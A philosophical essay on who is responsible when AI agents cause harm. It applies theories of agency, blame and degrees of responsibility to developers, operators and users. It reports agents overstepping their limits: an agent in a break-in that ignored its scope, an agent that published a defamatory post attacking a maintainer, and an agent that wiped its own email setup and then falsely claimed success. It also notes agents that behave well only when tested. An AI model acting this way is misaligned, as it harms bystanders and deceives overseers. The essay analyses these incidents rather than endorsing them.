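Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident seem to meet part of this condition. One paused because it thought it should not do unauthorised harm, and at least one refused to take part. Another noted that the attack was out of scope and carried on, much like a person who sees a moral reason and acts against it. Or perhaps it only wrote what people tend to write in that position, with no effect on what it did next. To find out, researchers would have to vary the reasons and see whether the agents'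 behaviour changes, for example whether they stop more often when the target is a hospital than when it is an abandoned test server. Even then, if one run of a model refuses and another carries on, it isn't clear whether to count them as one process or two.

Harry Frankfurt's theory has a different requirement. He thinks that a person, unlike most animals, cares which of her desires move her to act. An addict may hate the craving that moves him, or he may be glad of it and so make it his own. Frankfurt calls a creature with no such preferences a *wanton*, and adds that a wanton may be very good at working out how to get what it wants. On this theory, planning further ahead does not bring an AI agent closer to being responsible. A chain of 50 intermediate goals is evidence that the agent is good at finding means, not that it cares what moves it. One agent at Hugging Face wrote that the group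 had "diverged" from its task, but it could have noticed this without approving or objecting.

Other theories start from the practice of blaming. P. F. Strawson argued in 1962 that holding someone responsible means being open to feelings such as resentment towards her, and that we suspend those feelings towards people we can only manage or treat. Michael McKenna compares blame to a turn in a conversation, to which the wrongdoer can reply by explaining herself, apologising or disputing the charge. An agent built on a language model can write a fluent apology, so it may look most like a moral agent on these theories. But by the time the tenant complains about her photographs, the run that deleted them has probably ended. The system that answers her may have no record of it beyond the logs and can only construct a plausible explanation. A sincere apology also involves a commitment to act differently.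 The letting agency could write that commitment into the agent's instructions, but then the agency would be keeping the commitment.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies confer to solve practical problems, and argues that looking for the right test is a mistake. It proposes giving an AI system some of these rights and duties without the others. Its precedent is maritime law, which lets a claimant sue a ship. Nobody thinks the ship is conscious, but a court can seize and sell it even if its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. A court could likewise seize the funds of an AI agent that pays for its own servers and has outlived its owner.

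Holding an AI system itself liable, as a court does with a ship it seizes, is a sensible way to compensate victims when nobody else can be found. It is harder to see how a society could make blame appropriate just by deciding that it is, since the court has no reason to resent the ship. Leibo and colleagues would reject this distinction between liability and blame, because they think communities confer moral status in the same way as legal status. But their view implies that a community would not be mistaken to resent ships if it found doing so useful, which seems implausible.

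### Can an optimiser respect a norm?

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that no system of the current kind could be a moral agent. The argument concerns language models that developers train with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those rankings as a single score, and training adjusts the first model to score highly. In outline:

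1. A system governed by norms must be able to treat some boundaries as not for sale at any price. It must also be able to stop when it is about to cross one, without weighing whether stopping pays.
2. Maximising a score determines everything that these language models do.
3. A system that only maximises a score will give up any boundary for a large enough gain. It never really stops, but only moves on to the next-best option.

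Sarma concludes that such models cannot be governed by norms, however large they become. If a system assigns accuracy 100 points, it will sacrifice accuracy as soon as doing so gains 101 points of user satisfaction. Training it to refuse certain requests only raises the number of points needed to outweigh a refusal.

The second premise is doubtful because it confuses how a model is trained with how it works afterwards. Training maximises a score, but a finished model in ordinary use produces text using habits it acquired in training, usually without calculating a score. Sarma makes the same distinction for people, in reply to the objection that they also optimise for things such as wealth and status. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but it made us "adaptation-executors rather than fitness-maximizers". We act through the mechanisms that selection produced, which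 can include an ability to stop and refuse.

A trained network seems to be in much the same position. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin was following a habit from training even where it no longer earned reward. Sarma points out that people have brain mechanisms that can override the pull of reward. Networks may have nothing similar, but researchers would have to establish that by examining them, because it doesn't follow from how developers trained them.

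A program that maximises a score can also have firm boundaries. It can discard every plan that deletes a tenant's records and then choose the highest-scoring plan among the rest, so it will never choose the deletion, however high that plan would score. Sarma classes such rules as external management, because a finite list of bans can't cover every situation that a norm covers. That is a good reason to doubt the list, but it shifts the difficulty from maximising a score to recognising a wrong the program has not met before. The first premise may also set too high a standard for people. Most of us would lie to save a life, yet others can still blame us when we lie to save money.

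Sarma has better evidence for the more modest claim that the boundaries in present models are often weak. Models trained on human feedback agree with users' false statements to please them, and cleverly worded requests get models to do things that developers trained them to refuse. The agents at Hugging Face also disregarded a ban that kept them from passing. These failures are a reason not to rely on such systems to restrain themselves, but they don't show that the systems aren't moral agents, since people with weak principles are still moral agents.

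### Designed agents and manipulated people

Hakli and Mäkelä argue in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016) and *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) that an AI system with every capacity these theories require would still not be responsible, because it would be a product of engineering. Both papers rely on Alfred Mele's view that responsibility depends on a person's history as well as her present abilities. Mele imagines two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works extremely hard because of values she has developed over many years. Beth cared about many other things until her dean hired brainwashers to give her Ann's values overnight. The two now have the same commitment to work, but in Mele's view only Ann is responsible for hers.

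If an AI system is like Beth, the argument is simple:

1. People are not responsible for acts that come from values others installed in them without their having any say.
2. Engineers install an AI system's values in this way.
3. So an AI system is not responsible for acts that come from those values.

The comparison isn't exact, because Beth already had values she could have used to judge the new ones, and the brainwashers bypassed that ability. A new AI system has no earlier self for its developer to bypass. It is more like a person whom somebody designed from the start. Philosophers have invented several such people in arguments about free will.

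In one of Mele's examples, a goddess called Diana lives in a *deterministic* universe, in which the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. She wants a certain event to occur in 30 years. She assembles a fertilised egg, atom by atom, having worked out that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring about the event after careful, rational thought. Ernie has excellent self-control, and Diana never interferes with him again. If her plan means that he isn't responsible for the event, it is hard to see how anyone else in that universe could be responsible for anything, since the past fixed their actions just as firmly, though no goddess intended them. Mele does not commit to the conclusion that determinism rules out responsibility.

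Derk Pereboom argues for that conclusion through four cases. In each, a man called Plum murders a woman called White for selfish reasons. Plum responds to reasons, endorses his desire to kill her, and could adjust his conduct to moral reasons in other circumstances. The cases differ only in what made him reason as he did.

1. Neuroscientists press a button just before he deliberates. This makes his reasoning selfish, and the murder inevitably follows.
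2. Neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, and in these circumstances the programming leads inevitably to the murder.
3. His family and community trained him to reason that way before he was old enough to resist, with the same result.
4. He had a normal upbringing in a deterministic universe.

Pereboom expects us to excuse Plum in the first case. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next could make Plum responsible, so we must excuse him in the fourth case as well.

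In Pereboom's cases, an AI system looks most like the Plum whom neuroscientists programmed. But Pereboom designed the cases to cast doubt on everyone's responsibility. Anyone who excuses an AI agent for the same reason as the programmed Plum therefore has to explain why a person with a normal upbringing is different. Otherwise, that reason also excuses the agent's developer.

In *Artificial Moral Agency* (2023), Gudmunsen asked whether anyone could design a moral agent. Gudmunsen's 2025 reply to Hakli and Mäkelä in *Ethics and Information Technology* reviews how philosophers have responded to cases like Plum's. It concludes that designed agents can be responsible on every mainstream theory, though some theories put much tighter limits on how developers could build them.

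The limits would vary because philosophers disagree about what responsibility requires. Some accept that even a manipulated Plum is responsible if he has all the abilities that Pereboom describes. For them, only the machine's abilities would matter, and its origin would not excuse it. Others think that a responsible person must have had some chance to question the values she started with. By that standard, an AI system could be responsible only if its developer let it revise its own values, which most developers try hard to prevent. Still others think that the past must not settle what a responsible person chooses. Many language models pick their next word partly at random, but this would hardly satisfy these philosophers, because chance does not give the system control over what it chooses.

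The comparison with manipulation fits harmful intermediate goals poorly in any case. Diana planned the event that Ernie would bring about, but OpenAI didn't plan the break-in. A developer's influence could be so general that it is more like a strict upbringing than a remote control. Pereboom answers that the planner doesn't matter, because we would excuse Plum just as readily if a machine that had formed by chance affected him in the same way. That may be right, but Hakli and Mäkelä's argument requires that Plum be excused because somebody designed him, and on Pereboom's account that isn't the reason. The doubts about what current agents can do are a better reason to deny that they are responsible than the fact that somebody made them.

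### Blame is not a pie

If some future agent did qualify for blame, its makers would not necessarily be less to blame. Alex Kaiserman, developing an argument by Michael Zimmerman, uses the term *pie fallacy* for the mistake of supposing that each outcome comes with a fixed amount of responsibility that everyone involved must divide. If two people plan a murder together, for example, neither can claim to be only half to blame.

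Kaiserman imagines an assassin who shoots and kills someone. He then adds a second assassin, whose equally deadly bullet strikes at the same moment. If responsibility were a fixed quantity divided between them, the first assassin would now be less responsible, although he did the same thing with the same result. He could reduce his responsibility further by bringing more assassins. Kaiserman concludes that how responsible a person is depends on facts about that person, the outcome and the connection between them.

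Another person's act can still change that connection. In another of Kaiserman's cases, a man plants a bomb outside his enemy's house and lights the fuse, but it goes out. Another of the victim's enemies happens to walk past and relights it, and the bomb kills the victim. The bomber seems less responsible for the death than if his own fuse had burned down. But the same would seem true if lightning had relit it, so the passer-by's guilt can't be what reduces the bomber's responsibility. Kaiserman argues that the bomber is less responsible because lighting the fuse was not enough, in the circumstances, to cause the death.

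We can use the lightning example to test cases involving AI. Suppose a crude clean-up script had deleted the tenant's photographs instead of the AI agent, and the letting agency had the same evidence beforehand that this might happen. The manager who switched off the backups would have been just as careless. So whether the AI is a moral agent seems to make no difference to how much she is to blame.

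The agent's moral status could still matter under Hart and Honoré's rule on intervening acts, but mainly for a user who had no duty to contain the agent.

An AI system's makers could also be relieved of blame if the system left them without the knowledge or control that blame requires. If an agent behaves well whenever it detects a test, and no reasonable method would have exposed this, the developer has a better excuse than most. That excuse rests on the developer's ignorance, so it would be equally good if the agent were incapable of guilt.

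The pie fallacy can also make people look more responsible than they are. Sarma argues that since an AI system can bear no responsibility, accountability remains "entirely concentrated on human actors": developers for the design, operators for how they use the system, and the staff who check its output for checking it properly. People may well have all those duties, but the AI system's lack of responsibility would make them accountable for every harm only if someone had to be to blame for each one. Otherwise, ruling out the AI system leaves each person as responsible as before, which in some cases means not responsible at all.

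People outside philosophy also don't always treat blame as a fixed amount to be divided. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) found that blaming the AI system did not shift blame away from the developer, and that attitudes to the developer tended to follow judgements of the system. Some participants may have treated the system and its developer as one thing, while others may have thought that a developer answers for its system as a supervisor answers for a subordinate. Either way, the result is some evidence against Wasserziehr's worry, though a company's lawyers and publicists could still exploit the idea that the AI system is to blame.

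Compensation payments, unlike shares of blame, are normally supposed to add up to a fixed total, the victim's loss. If the letting agency's AI agent had funds of its own and a court awarded them to the tenant, the agency would have less to pay. Legal personality for AI systems could therefore reduce the compensation their makers owe without making the makers any less to blame.

### A company and its members

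Christian List compares AI systems with companies, which also pursue goals without being human. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) argues that some organised groups are moral agents, and that a group's responsibility does not reduce to its members' responsibility. He and Philip Pettit set three conditions: the group must face a choice that matters morally, be able to judge the options, and have enough control to act on its judgement. List thinks an AI system might also meet similar conditions.

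A company's judgement can differ from that of most people in it. Suppose, in an example of the kind List and Pettit use, that three directors have to decide whether to release an AI agent. They agree to release it only if the tests were sufficient and the buyers know the risks.

| | Were the tests sufficient? | Do buyers know the risks? | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First director** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
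| **Second director** | Yes | No | No |
| **Third director** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on the two questions and then applies its rule, the company releases the agent even though two of the three directors think it shouldn't. It makes sense to ask the company for its reasons, because no single director's reasons explain the decision. The directors may also have to answer for it. The two who objected, for instance, accepted a procedure that could overrule a well-founded doubt.

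Something similar can happen with knowledge. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing nearly 200 people. An inquiry found failures throughout the company that ran it, and ships had sailed with their doors open before. Prosecutors charged seven employees with manslaughter, but the case collapsed. Communication within the company was so poor that prosecutors couldn't prove the defendants knew about the earlier incidents. On List's view, the company could be to blame even if none of the seven was. Kaiserman doubts that such cases leave every individual blameless, because somebody had probably failed earlier to fix the poor communication. The two views are compatible, since the company and a negligent manager can both be fully to blame.

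List's view is also relevant to OpenAI, where the staff who saw the early warnings did not lead the response in July. If a company's responsibility doesn't reduce to that of its members, OpenAI may have known enough to be blameworthy even if no single person there did.

People don't excuse guilty directors because their company is also guilty, and a guilty AI agent would be no better an excuse for the company that runs it. The comparison is less helpful on whether an AI agent can be guilty. People within a company can read a complaint, feel ashamed of what the company did and change its rules. If a company can be blamed only because it has such members, that reasoning doesn't extend to an AI agent, which has no people in it. It is also unsettled whether companies themselves can be responsible. People often assume that responsibility requires free will, but *Do group agents have free will?*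 (2025) observes that very few philosophers have examined its title question in depth.

According to *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on List's work, List would permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is designed to be moral or somebody has agreed in advance to take over liability for it. The comment objects that moral AI is too much to demand, given the technical difficulties and the other ways of checking a system's quality. It also argues that such agreements can plausibly fill a gap only if there are independent grounds for holding the group responsible. This seems right about blame, since a contract to pay for whatever its agent does doesn't make a firm guilty of something it had no reasonable way to prevent.

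### The taxi's intellect and will

The philosopher David Danks and the computer scientist Mike Kirby have proposed using an idea from medieval theology to decide whether a system or its developer is responsible. Theologians wondered how people could be responsible for what they did if God had made them and already knew how they would act. Thomas Aquinas distinguished the *intellect*, which presents possible actions, from the *will*, which chooses among them. On Danks and Kirby's account of him, people are responsible for an action if they chose it from several options, but not if their intellect presented only that one.

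Danks and Kirby suggest that a developer supplies an AI system's intellect by programming its abilities and limits, and that the system exercises a kind of will when it chooses within those limits, especially in a situation nobody programmed it for. They imagine a self-driving taxi that hits a pedestrian on a crossing while on its way to a passenger. If the developer wrote explicit rules for crossings, the act came from the taxi's intellect and the developer is responsible. But if the crossing had unusual markings, or the taxi had learned something its developer did not intend, the act came mainly from the taxi's will and the taxi is responsible.

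By this standard, the system would be responsible for most of the harmful intermediate goals it sets itself. The letting agency's AI agent, for example, could have freed the space in several ways, and nobody had programmed it to delete the tenant's folder.

One objection is that the proposal gives developers a reason to build systems that choose unexpectedly. Developers would be responsible for what happens at crossings if they wrote careful rules for them, but not if they left the taxi to work out what to do, even if the rules would have been safer.

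It is also unclear what anyone gains by holding the taxi responsible. In an ancient story, a man on the Greek island of Thasos used to flog the statue of a dead athlete he had hated, until one night it fell and killed him. His sons prosecuted the statue for murder, and the Thasians convicted it and threw it into the sea. A taxi can do far more than a statue, but being able to choose routes and speeds is not enough for it to understand a charge or care about a punishment.

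Even if the taxi had a will in the relevant sense, that would relieve its developer only if there were a fixed amount of responsibility to divide, so that the taxi's share reduced the developer's. Crossings with worn or unusual markings are common, so a developer that never tested the taxi on them was careless, whatever the taxi chose to do at one.

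## Dividing responsibility among developers, operators and users

A developer that never tested its taxi at worn crossings was careless, but so was a firm that ran the taxi in a town full of them. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the difficulty of assigning responsibility in such cases *the problem of many hands*. He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for it. Part of the difficulty is finding out who did what, but even when everyone knows that, each person can point to others whose contributions mattered just as much.

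### What each party controls

Responsibility is easier to divide because the developer, operator and user of an AI agent have different jobs. The developer shapes the agent's dispositions, such as how hard it keeps trying after a refusal, whether it asks before doing something irreversible, and whose instructions it follows. The developer can also test those dispositions in thousands of situations before anyone relies on the agent. The operator decides what the agent can access, what it may do without approval, who can give it instructions and whether anyone monitors it. The user chooses the task and its wording, and sometimes knows things the other two don't. The clerk at the letting agency, for example, might know that a tenant is disputing her deposit.

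*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides the work between a "provider", who shapes an agent through training and built-in constraints, and an "owner", who does so through instruction files, permissions and settings. In the study, twenty researchers tried for two weeks to break agents that ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to a memory, messaging accounts and the controls of a computer. The people who write such software are developers too, since their default settings affect every agent that runs on it.

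These differences suggest who is best placed to prevent which intermediate goals:

| Intermediate goal | Best placed to prevent it | How |
|---|---|---|
| A habit from training, such as getting round any refusal | Developer | Test for the habit and stop rewarding it |
| Using access the task doesn't need, such as searching a mailbox | Operator | Withhold the access |
| An irreversible step, such as deleting records | Operator | Keep backups or require approval |
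| A goal planted by an outsider, such as paying into a thief's account | Operator, with the developer's help | Limit who can instruct the agent, and train it to distrust strangers |
| A harmful step that the task makes necessary | User, if she knows | Change or drop the task |

As goal hierarchies get deeper, the user is the first to lose the ability to prevent harm, because she can seldom guess the later steps. The operator doesn't need to guess them, because an agent without access to a mailbox can't search it at any step. The developer's influence also extends to every step, but less reliably. In one of Shapira and colleagues' tests, an agent refused a stranger's direct request for the Social Security number in an email, but when the stranger asked for the whole email, the agent handed it over with the number still in it. An operator who had kept strangers from giving the agent instructions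 would have prevented this without anticipating the trick.

### Scoring each contribution

Being best placed to prevent a harm doesn't make someone the only person responsible for it. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a way to score how much an outcome depended on each party. If the outcome would not have happened had she alone acted differently, she scores 1. Otherwise, we count the smallest number of other things, $k$, that would have to change before the outcome depended on her:

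$$\text{degree of responsibility} = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

Someone who was not a cause scores 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of his six voters scores 1, because any of them could have changed the result by switching sides. If he wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch sides before any one voter could change the result, so each voter scores 1/6.

In the letting agency case, suppose any one of three safeguards would have saved the tenant's photographs. The developer could have made the agent ask before deleting anything, the agency could have kept backups, and the clerk could have told the agent to leave tenants' records alone. None of them did, but each could have prevented the loss without the others acting differently, so $k = 0$ for each party and all three score 1.

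Now suppose a tenant's bank details are exposed online. A fault in the developer's software copied them into a public log, and the agency had also stored them in a folder it left open to the public. Either fault alone would have exposed them. The exposure would have depended on the developer's fault only if the agency had closed its folder. That is one change, so $k = 1$ and the developer scores 1/2. The agency scores 1/2 for the same reason.

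The scores in the photographs case add up to 3, so Chockler and Halpern avoid the pie fallacy of treating responsibility as a fixed amount to be divided. But in the bank details case, the developer's score is half what it would be if the agency had been careful, and Kaiserman's example of the extra assassins shows why blame doesn't shrink like that. The score makes more sense as a measure of how critical each party's conduct was. It is useful for prevention, because it shows that repairing only one of the two faults would have left the tenant exposed. Similarly, if all three safeguards had been in place, each would have scored 1/3 for the photographs' survival, and the photographs would have survived the failure of any two.

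The number of steps between a person's action and the harm doesn't affect these scores. If the clerk's request led to a search, the search to a list of old folders, and the list to a deletion, she scores 1 as long as each step needed the one before it, and the same would be true of thirty steps. If distance from the harm excuses her, it must be because she knew less about what would happen.

Chockler and Halpern bring in knowledge through a separate *degree of blame*. It is the score a party could expect, given what she believed before she acted:

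$$\text{degree of blame} = \sum_i p_i \, r_i$$

$p_i$ is the probability she gave to situation $i$, and $r_i$ is her degree of responsibility for the harm in that situation. Suppose the manager who switches off the backups thinks there is a 10% chance that the other two safeguards are missing and the agent will delete something important, and expects no harm otherwise. Her degree of blame is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. If she also gives a 20% chance to a situation in which her fault would be one of two faults that are each enough to cause the harm, her degree of blame rises to 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2.

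A person's degree of responsibility for an outcome can differ greatly from their degree of blame. Chockler and Halpern imagine a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

The degree of blame depends heavily on which beliefs go into the formula. If a doctor doesn't know that a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure and his patient dies, his degree of blame is 0 based on his own beliefs. A lawyer could argue that he should have read the literature and measured the patient's blood pressure, and the beliefs he would then have had give a much higher figure. Similarly, a developer that never tests its agent could get a very low figure based on its own beliefs.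 Using the beliefs the developer should have had prevents it from lowering its blame by not testing, but the formula doesn't specify what those beliefs are.

Chockler and Halpern also deliberately leave out people's intentions and the other actions open to them, though they acknowledge that moral judgements need both. The clerk's ordinary request scores 1, because the agent would have deleted nothing if she hadn't asked it to free up space. The manager's decision to switch off the backups also scores 1. The calculation leaves out the manager's duty to protect the records and the fact that protecting them would have cost only a few pounds a month. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refinement that considers how normal or typical events are. That might distinguish the request from the missing backup, but only if we have already decided that backups are normal. *Causality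 and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports that the degrees of responsibility roughly match how people allocate it. That is a reason to trust them as a description of people's judgements, but those judgements could still be unfair.

### Decisions made in order

Developers, operators and users usually decide one after another, which the calculation so far does not account for. Jiang and Naumov (2025) study such decisions in *Higher-Order Responsibility*. They use a stricter test, under which a person is responsible for a bad outcome only if she had a choice that would have prevented it no matter what anyone else did. There is a responsibility gap if nobody had such a choice, and *diffusion* of responsibility if several people had one.

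Their main example is two factories on a river where 15 kg of a pollutant will kill the fish. If each factory has 10 kg and both dump it, either could have saved the fish by holding back, so both are responsible, as with the three missing safeguards. If each has 20 kg and they decide at the same time, neither could have guaranteed that the fish would live, so neither is responsible. Chockler and Halpern would give each factory a degree of responsibility of 1/2 if both dumped their 20 kg.

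Now suppose factory A decides first and factory B can see what it did. If A holds back and B dumps, B is responsible. If A dumps, the fish die whatever B does, and nobody had a choice that would have guaranteed their survival. But A could have made sure that somebody would be responsible for any deaths, because if A had held back, only B could have killed the fish. Jiang and Naumov say that A then has *second-order responsibility*, or responsibility for the fact that nobody is responsible for the deaths. They prove that when $n$ agents each act once, in a fixed sequence, somebody is always responsible for a bad outcome at order $n$ or lower.

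In an example with three factories, each of which dumps enough waste to cause the harm alone, the first to dump is always the one responsible. If a careless release, a careless installation and a careless request would each be enough for an AI agent to do harm, then by the same reasoning responsibility falls on the earliest careless party. An operator can't be responsible for failing to prevent harm that the developer had already made unavoidable.

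In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) give what looks like a proof that responsibility gaps always close, but it covers only what people could have done, not what they knew. They describe how Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light and broke his neck when the lorry behind hit his car. By their test the uncle is responsible for the collision, since he could have avoided it by driving on, yet few people would blame him. The theorem also doesn't require the responsible agent to be human. If we count the AI agent as the last to act, and it could have refrained, then it is responsible, and we still have to ask whether anyone can sensibly blame it. Jiang and Naumov suggest that its owners and manufacturers should probably take on that responsibility for now, but they don't prove this.

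Having people decide in sequence doesn't always close a first-order gap either. In many American states, a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If both refuse an innocent prisoner, neither could have saved him alone, whichever decided first. An operator creates the same problem by requiring two supervisors to agree before anyone can stop an agent. If either supervisor can stop it alone, both are responsible when neither does.

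Anyone can check an arrangement of three parties by hand, but large arrangements are harder. Jiang and Naumov prove that checking for gaps is $\Pi_3$-complete and checking for diffusion is $\Pi_2$-complete. Computer scientists expect no method to solve such problems quickly in every case, so a company running hundreds of agents that hand work to one another can't count on a general test to find every gap quickly.

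### Too many responsible people

Maximilian Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility: No Gap, but Abundance* that numerous people are typically responsible for the harm an AI system does. He thinks philosophers have been worrying about the wrong problem, and that the difficulty is dealing with so many responsible people in practice. The three missing safeguards fit this description. The developer, the agency and perhaps the clerk could each have saved the photographs, so the tenant's difficulty is that there are too many people to complain to.

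The obvious worry is that responsibility loses its force when so many people share it. Jiang and Naumov mention the "bystander effect", in which people who see something going wrong leave it to others to intervene, and the "circle of blame", in which everyone points to someone else. This doesn't refute Kiener, since a person who could have helped is no less responsible because others could have helped too. But people may still take less care if they expect others to be careful. Suppose one person checks an agent's permissions 90% of the time when she knows that nobody else will. If three people share the job and each checks only half the time, the chance that nobody checks is 0.5³, or about 12.5%, compared with 10% for one person alone. (These numbers are invented, and how people really behave is a matter for experiments.)

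An operator can reduce this problem by making one person responsible for each safeguard in advance. Everyone else still has some responsibility, so a colleague who notices that the backups have stopped should still say so.

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot suddenly returned control to pilots who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude. Much of the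 public discussion was about the pilots' mistakes.

A harder case is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. Vasquez was partly to blame because she had been looking at her phone, but she was still a crumple zone if blaming her let everyone else escape responsibility.

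One way to identify a crumple zone is to ask whether a careful person in that position could have done the job. An employee who has to approve 2,000 of an agent's steps in an eight-hour day has about 14 seconds for each. If she approves a harmful one, her degree of responsibility is 1, because she could have refused it. But most of the blame should go to whoever gave her that job, because they could have limited the agent's access instead.

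### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Two incidents from 2026 show how well this division works in real cases. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. He recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he refused a code change from an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun because the project required a human who understood any new code. The agent then searched for information about him and published an angry post that mixed facts with invented details and accused him of prejudice and insecurity. It listed "Research is weaponizable" among the lessons it had learned, and later apologised.

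The agent's operator came forward anonymously. In a statement quoted by Shambaugh, the operator says the agent's assigned goal was to find and fix bugs in scientific software. The operator also told it to write a blog, and when it reported comments, usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The Decoder reports that the operator denies commissioning the post or reading it before publication. The statement includes the line "I did tell it what to say", but this falls between two denials, so a "not" is probably missing.

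Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted without direction at 75%, that the operator directed or approved the attack at 20%, and that a human pretended to be an agent at 5%. His evidence includes the agent's activity record, which shows that it worked day and night for 59 hours and published the post eight hours in. Shapira and colleagues provide some evidence against the agent having acted without direction, since their OpenClaw agents rarely acted on their own initiative and usually asked for instructions. But the scheduling functions in their study often failed, and MJ Rathbun's operator had told it to set its own reminders.

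The person behind the account is to blame under all three possibilities, for carelessness in one case and malice in the others. Even if the agent acted alone, the operator could have prevented the attack by reading its posts before they went out. The file that set the agent's personality included the line "Don't stand down" and described the agent as a "scientific programming God". The operator doesn't know when some of these lines appeared, and the agent may have added them, because OpenClaw's default file includes an invitation for the agent to edit it. But an operator who lets an agent rewrite its own instructions and publish without review should expect it to insult someone eventually. The operator also left the agent running for six days after the attack, which is harder to excuse because the danger was obvious by then.

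The developers' responsibility is harder to assess, because the operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. Suppose there were three models, any of which would have written the post, and the operator would have tried another if one had refused. Each company's failure to train its model to refuse would then score 1/3, while the operator's failure to review the post would still score 1. The makers of OpenClaw also chose a default that lets an agent revise its own personality, though we don't know whether that made a difference here.

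The agent disputed that "the operator is responsible", in a comment that Shambaugh quotes. It argued that a boss can discipline or fire a subordinate, whereas an operator can do little to an agent beyond adding a note to its instructions. This is wrong, because the operator could have switched it off or taken away its blog. Shambaugh has a more serious worry, which is that whoever deploys an agent is in theory responsible for what it does, but in practice nobody can find out whose computer it is running on. In this case, the person most to blame came forward only by choice and has remained anonymous.

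### The agent that wiped its own mail

*Agents of Chaos* describes an agent called Ash that belonged to a researcher called Chris. Another researcher, Natalie, who had no authority over Ash, emailed it a made-up password and asked it to keep the password secret. When Ash revealed that a secret existed, she asked it to delete the email. It couldn't, because nobody had given it a tool for deleting messages. She kept pressing, and Ash eventually proposed resetting its whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" solution. She approved, and confirmed when Ash asked.

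Ash wiped the email setup on its own machine and lost access to its mail, and Chris had to reinstall everything. People have described this, less exactly, as an agent deleting its owner's mail server. Ash claimed to have deleted the secret message, but it was still in the account on the email company's website. As in the Hugging Face break-in, the agent did damage in pursuit of an intermediate goal that could not achieve its purpose.

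Several people could have prevented this. The model's developer could have trained it to check who has the authority to approve a destructive step. Chris, the operator, could have limited what strangers could ask for or provided a way to delete a single email. Natalie could have said no. If any one of these would have been enough by itself, each party has a degree of responsibility of 1.

Their degrees of blame differ greatly. Hardly anyone would expect a missing delete function to lead to the loss of a whole email setup, so Chris deserves almost no blame for not providing one. It was easier to foresee that an agent with broad control over its machine and no rule about whom to obey would let a stranger do damage. Natalie knew that the step was drastic and approved it twice. Ordinarily that might make her the most blameworthy person involved, but Chris's own research group had invited people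 to try to break the agents.

Ash asked for approval before the irreversible step, as many people recommend, but it asked the person who wanted the secret deleted. It should have asked the person whose mail it was about to lose. An approval rule therefore has to specify whose approval counts, and the operator is usually the only party who knows. Shapira and colleagues ask who is responsible when an agent's obedience to its owner conflicts with a promise to someone else, but they leave the question open.

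### Contracts that make the customer "solely responsible"

Developers often try to settle in advance, by contract, who is responsible. OpenClaw comes with the MIT licence, a standard free software licence that provides the program "as is" and excludes its authors' liability for any claim or damages. A commercial contract can go further and make the customer "solely responsible" for everything an agent does.

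Such a term can move costs between the parties that sign it. If the letting agency has promised to cover the developer's losses, it may have to repay whatever the developer pays the tenant. But the law limits such terms. In England, for example, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 stops a business from using a contract term to exclude its liability for negligently causing death or injury, and lets it exclude liability for other negligent losses only so far as is reasonable. Like Shambaugh, who hadn't agreed to the terms of the agent that attacked him, the tenant hasn't signed anything, so the contract can't take away her claim against the developer.

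Blame doesn't transfer in the same way. Suppose the developer knew that its agent tended to delete unopened folders and sold it without fixing the problem. The manager's signature on the agency's contract doesn't change what the developer knew or could have done, so the developer is as responsible and as blameworthy as before.

A contract can still affect blame indirectly, by changing what people know and what duties they have. If the contract warns that the agent may delete files without asking and requires the customer to keep backups, the agency knows about a specific danger and has accepted a duty it can easily perform. If it then keeps no backups, it is more to blame than it would have been without the warning. The developer may be less to blame if it could reasonably expect customers to comply and couldn't easily have made the agent ask first.

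The words "solely responsible" don't alert the agency to any particular danger, and they can't give it a duty to correct the agent's training, because only the developer can do that. If the developer added the clause because it already knew of a particular fault, the clause may even count against the developer, since it could have told the agency about the fault instead.

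## Harm that is nobody's fault

Suppose instead that the developer knew of no fault to disclose and that everyone took due care. The letting agency's AI agent has no permission to delete anything, so when a clerk asks it to free up disk space, it sets itself the goal of compressing old photographs. The developer had tested the compression method, the agency had tried it on sample files, and nobody could see any difference. But in one set of move-in photographs, compression removes a pale stain on a pale carpet. The tenant first asks for the photographs two months later, after the agency has overwritten its backups on a sensible schedule. She can't show that the stain was there when she moved in, so she loses her deposit because of the agent's intermediate goal, even though nobody did anything wrong.

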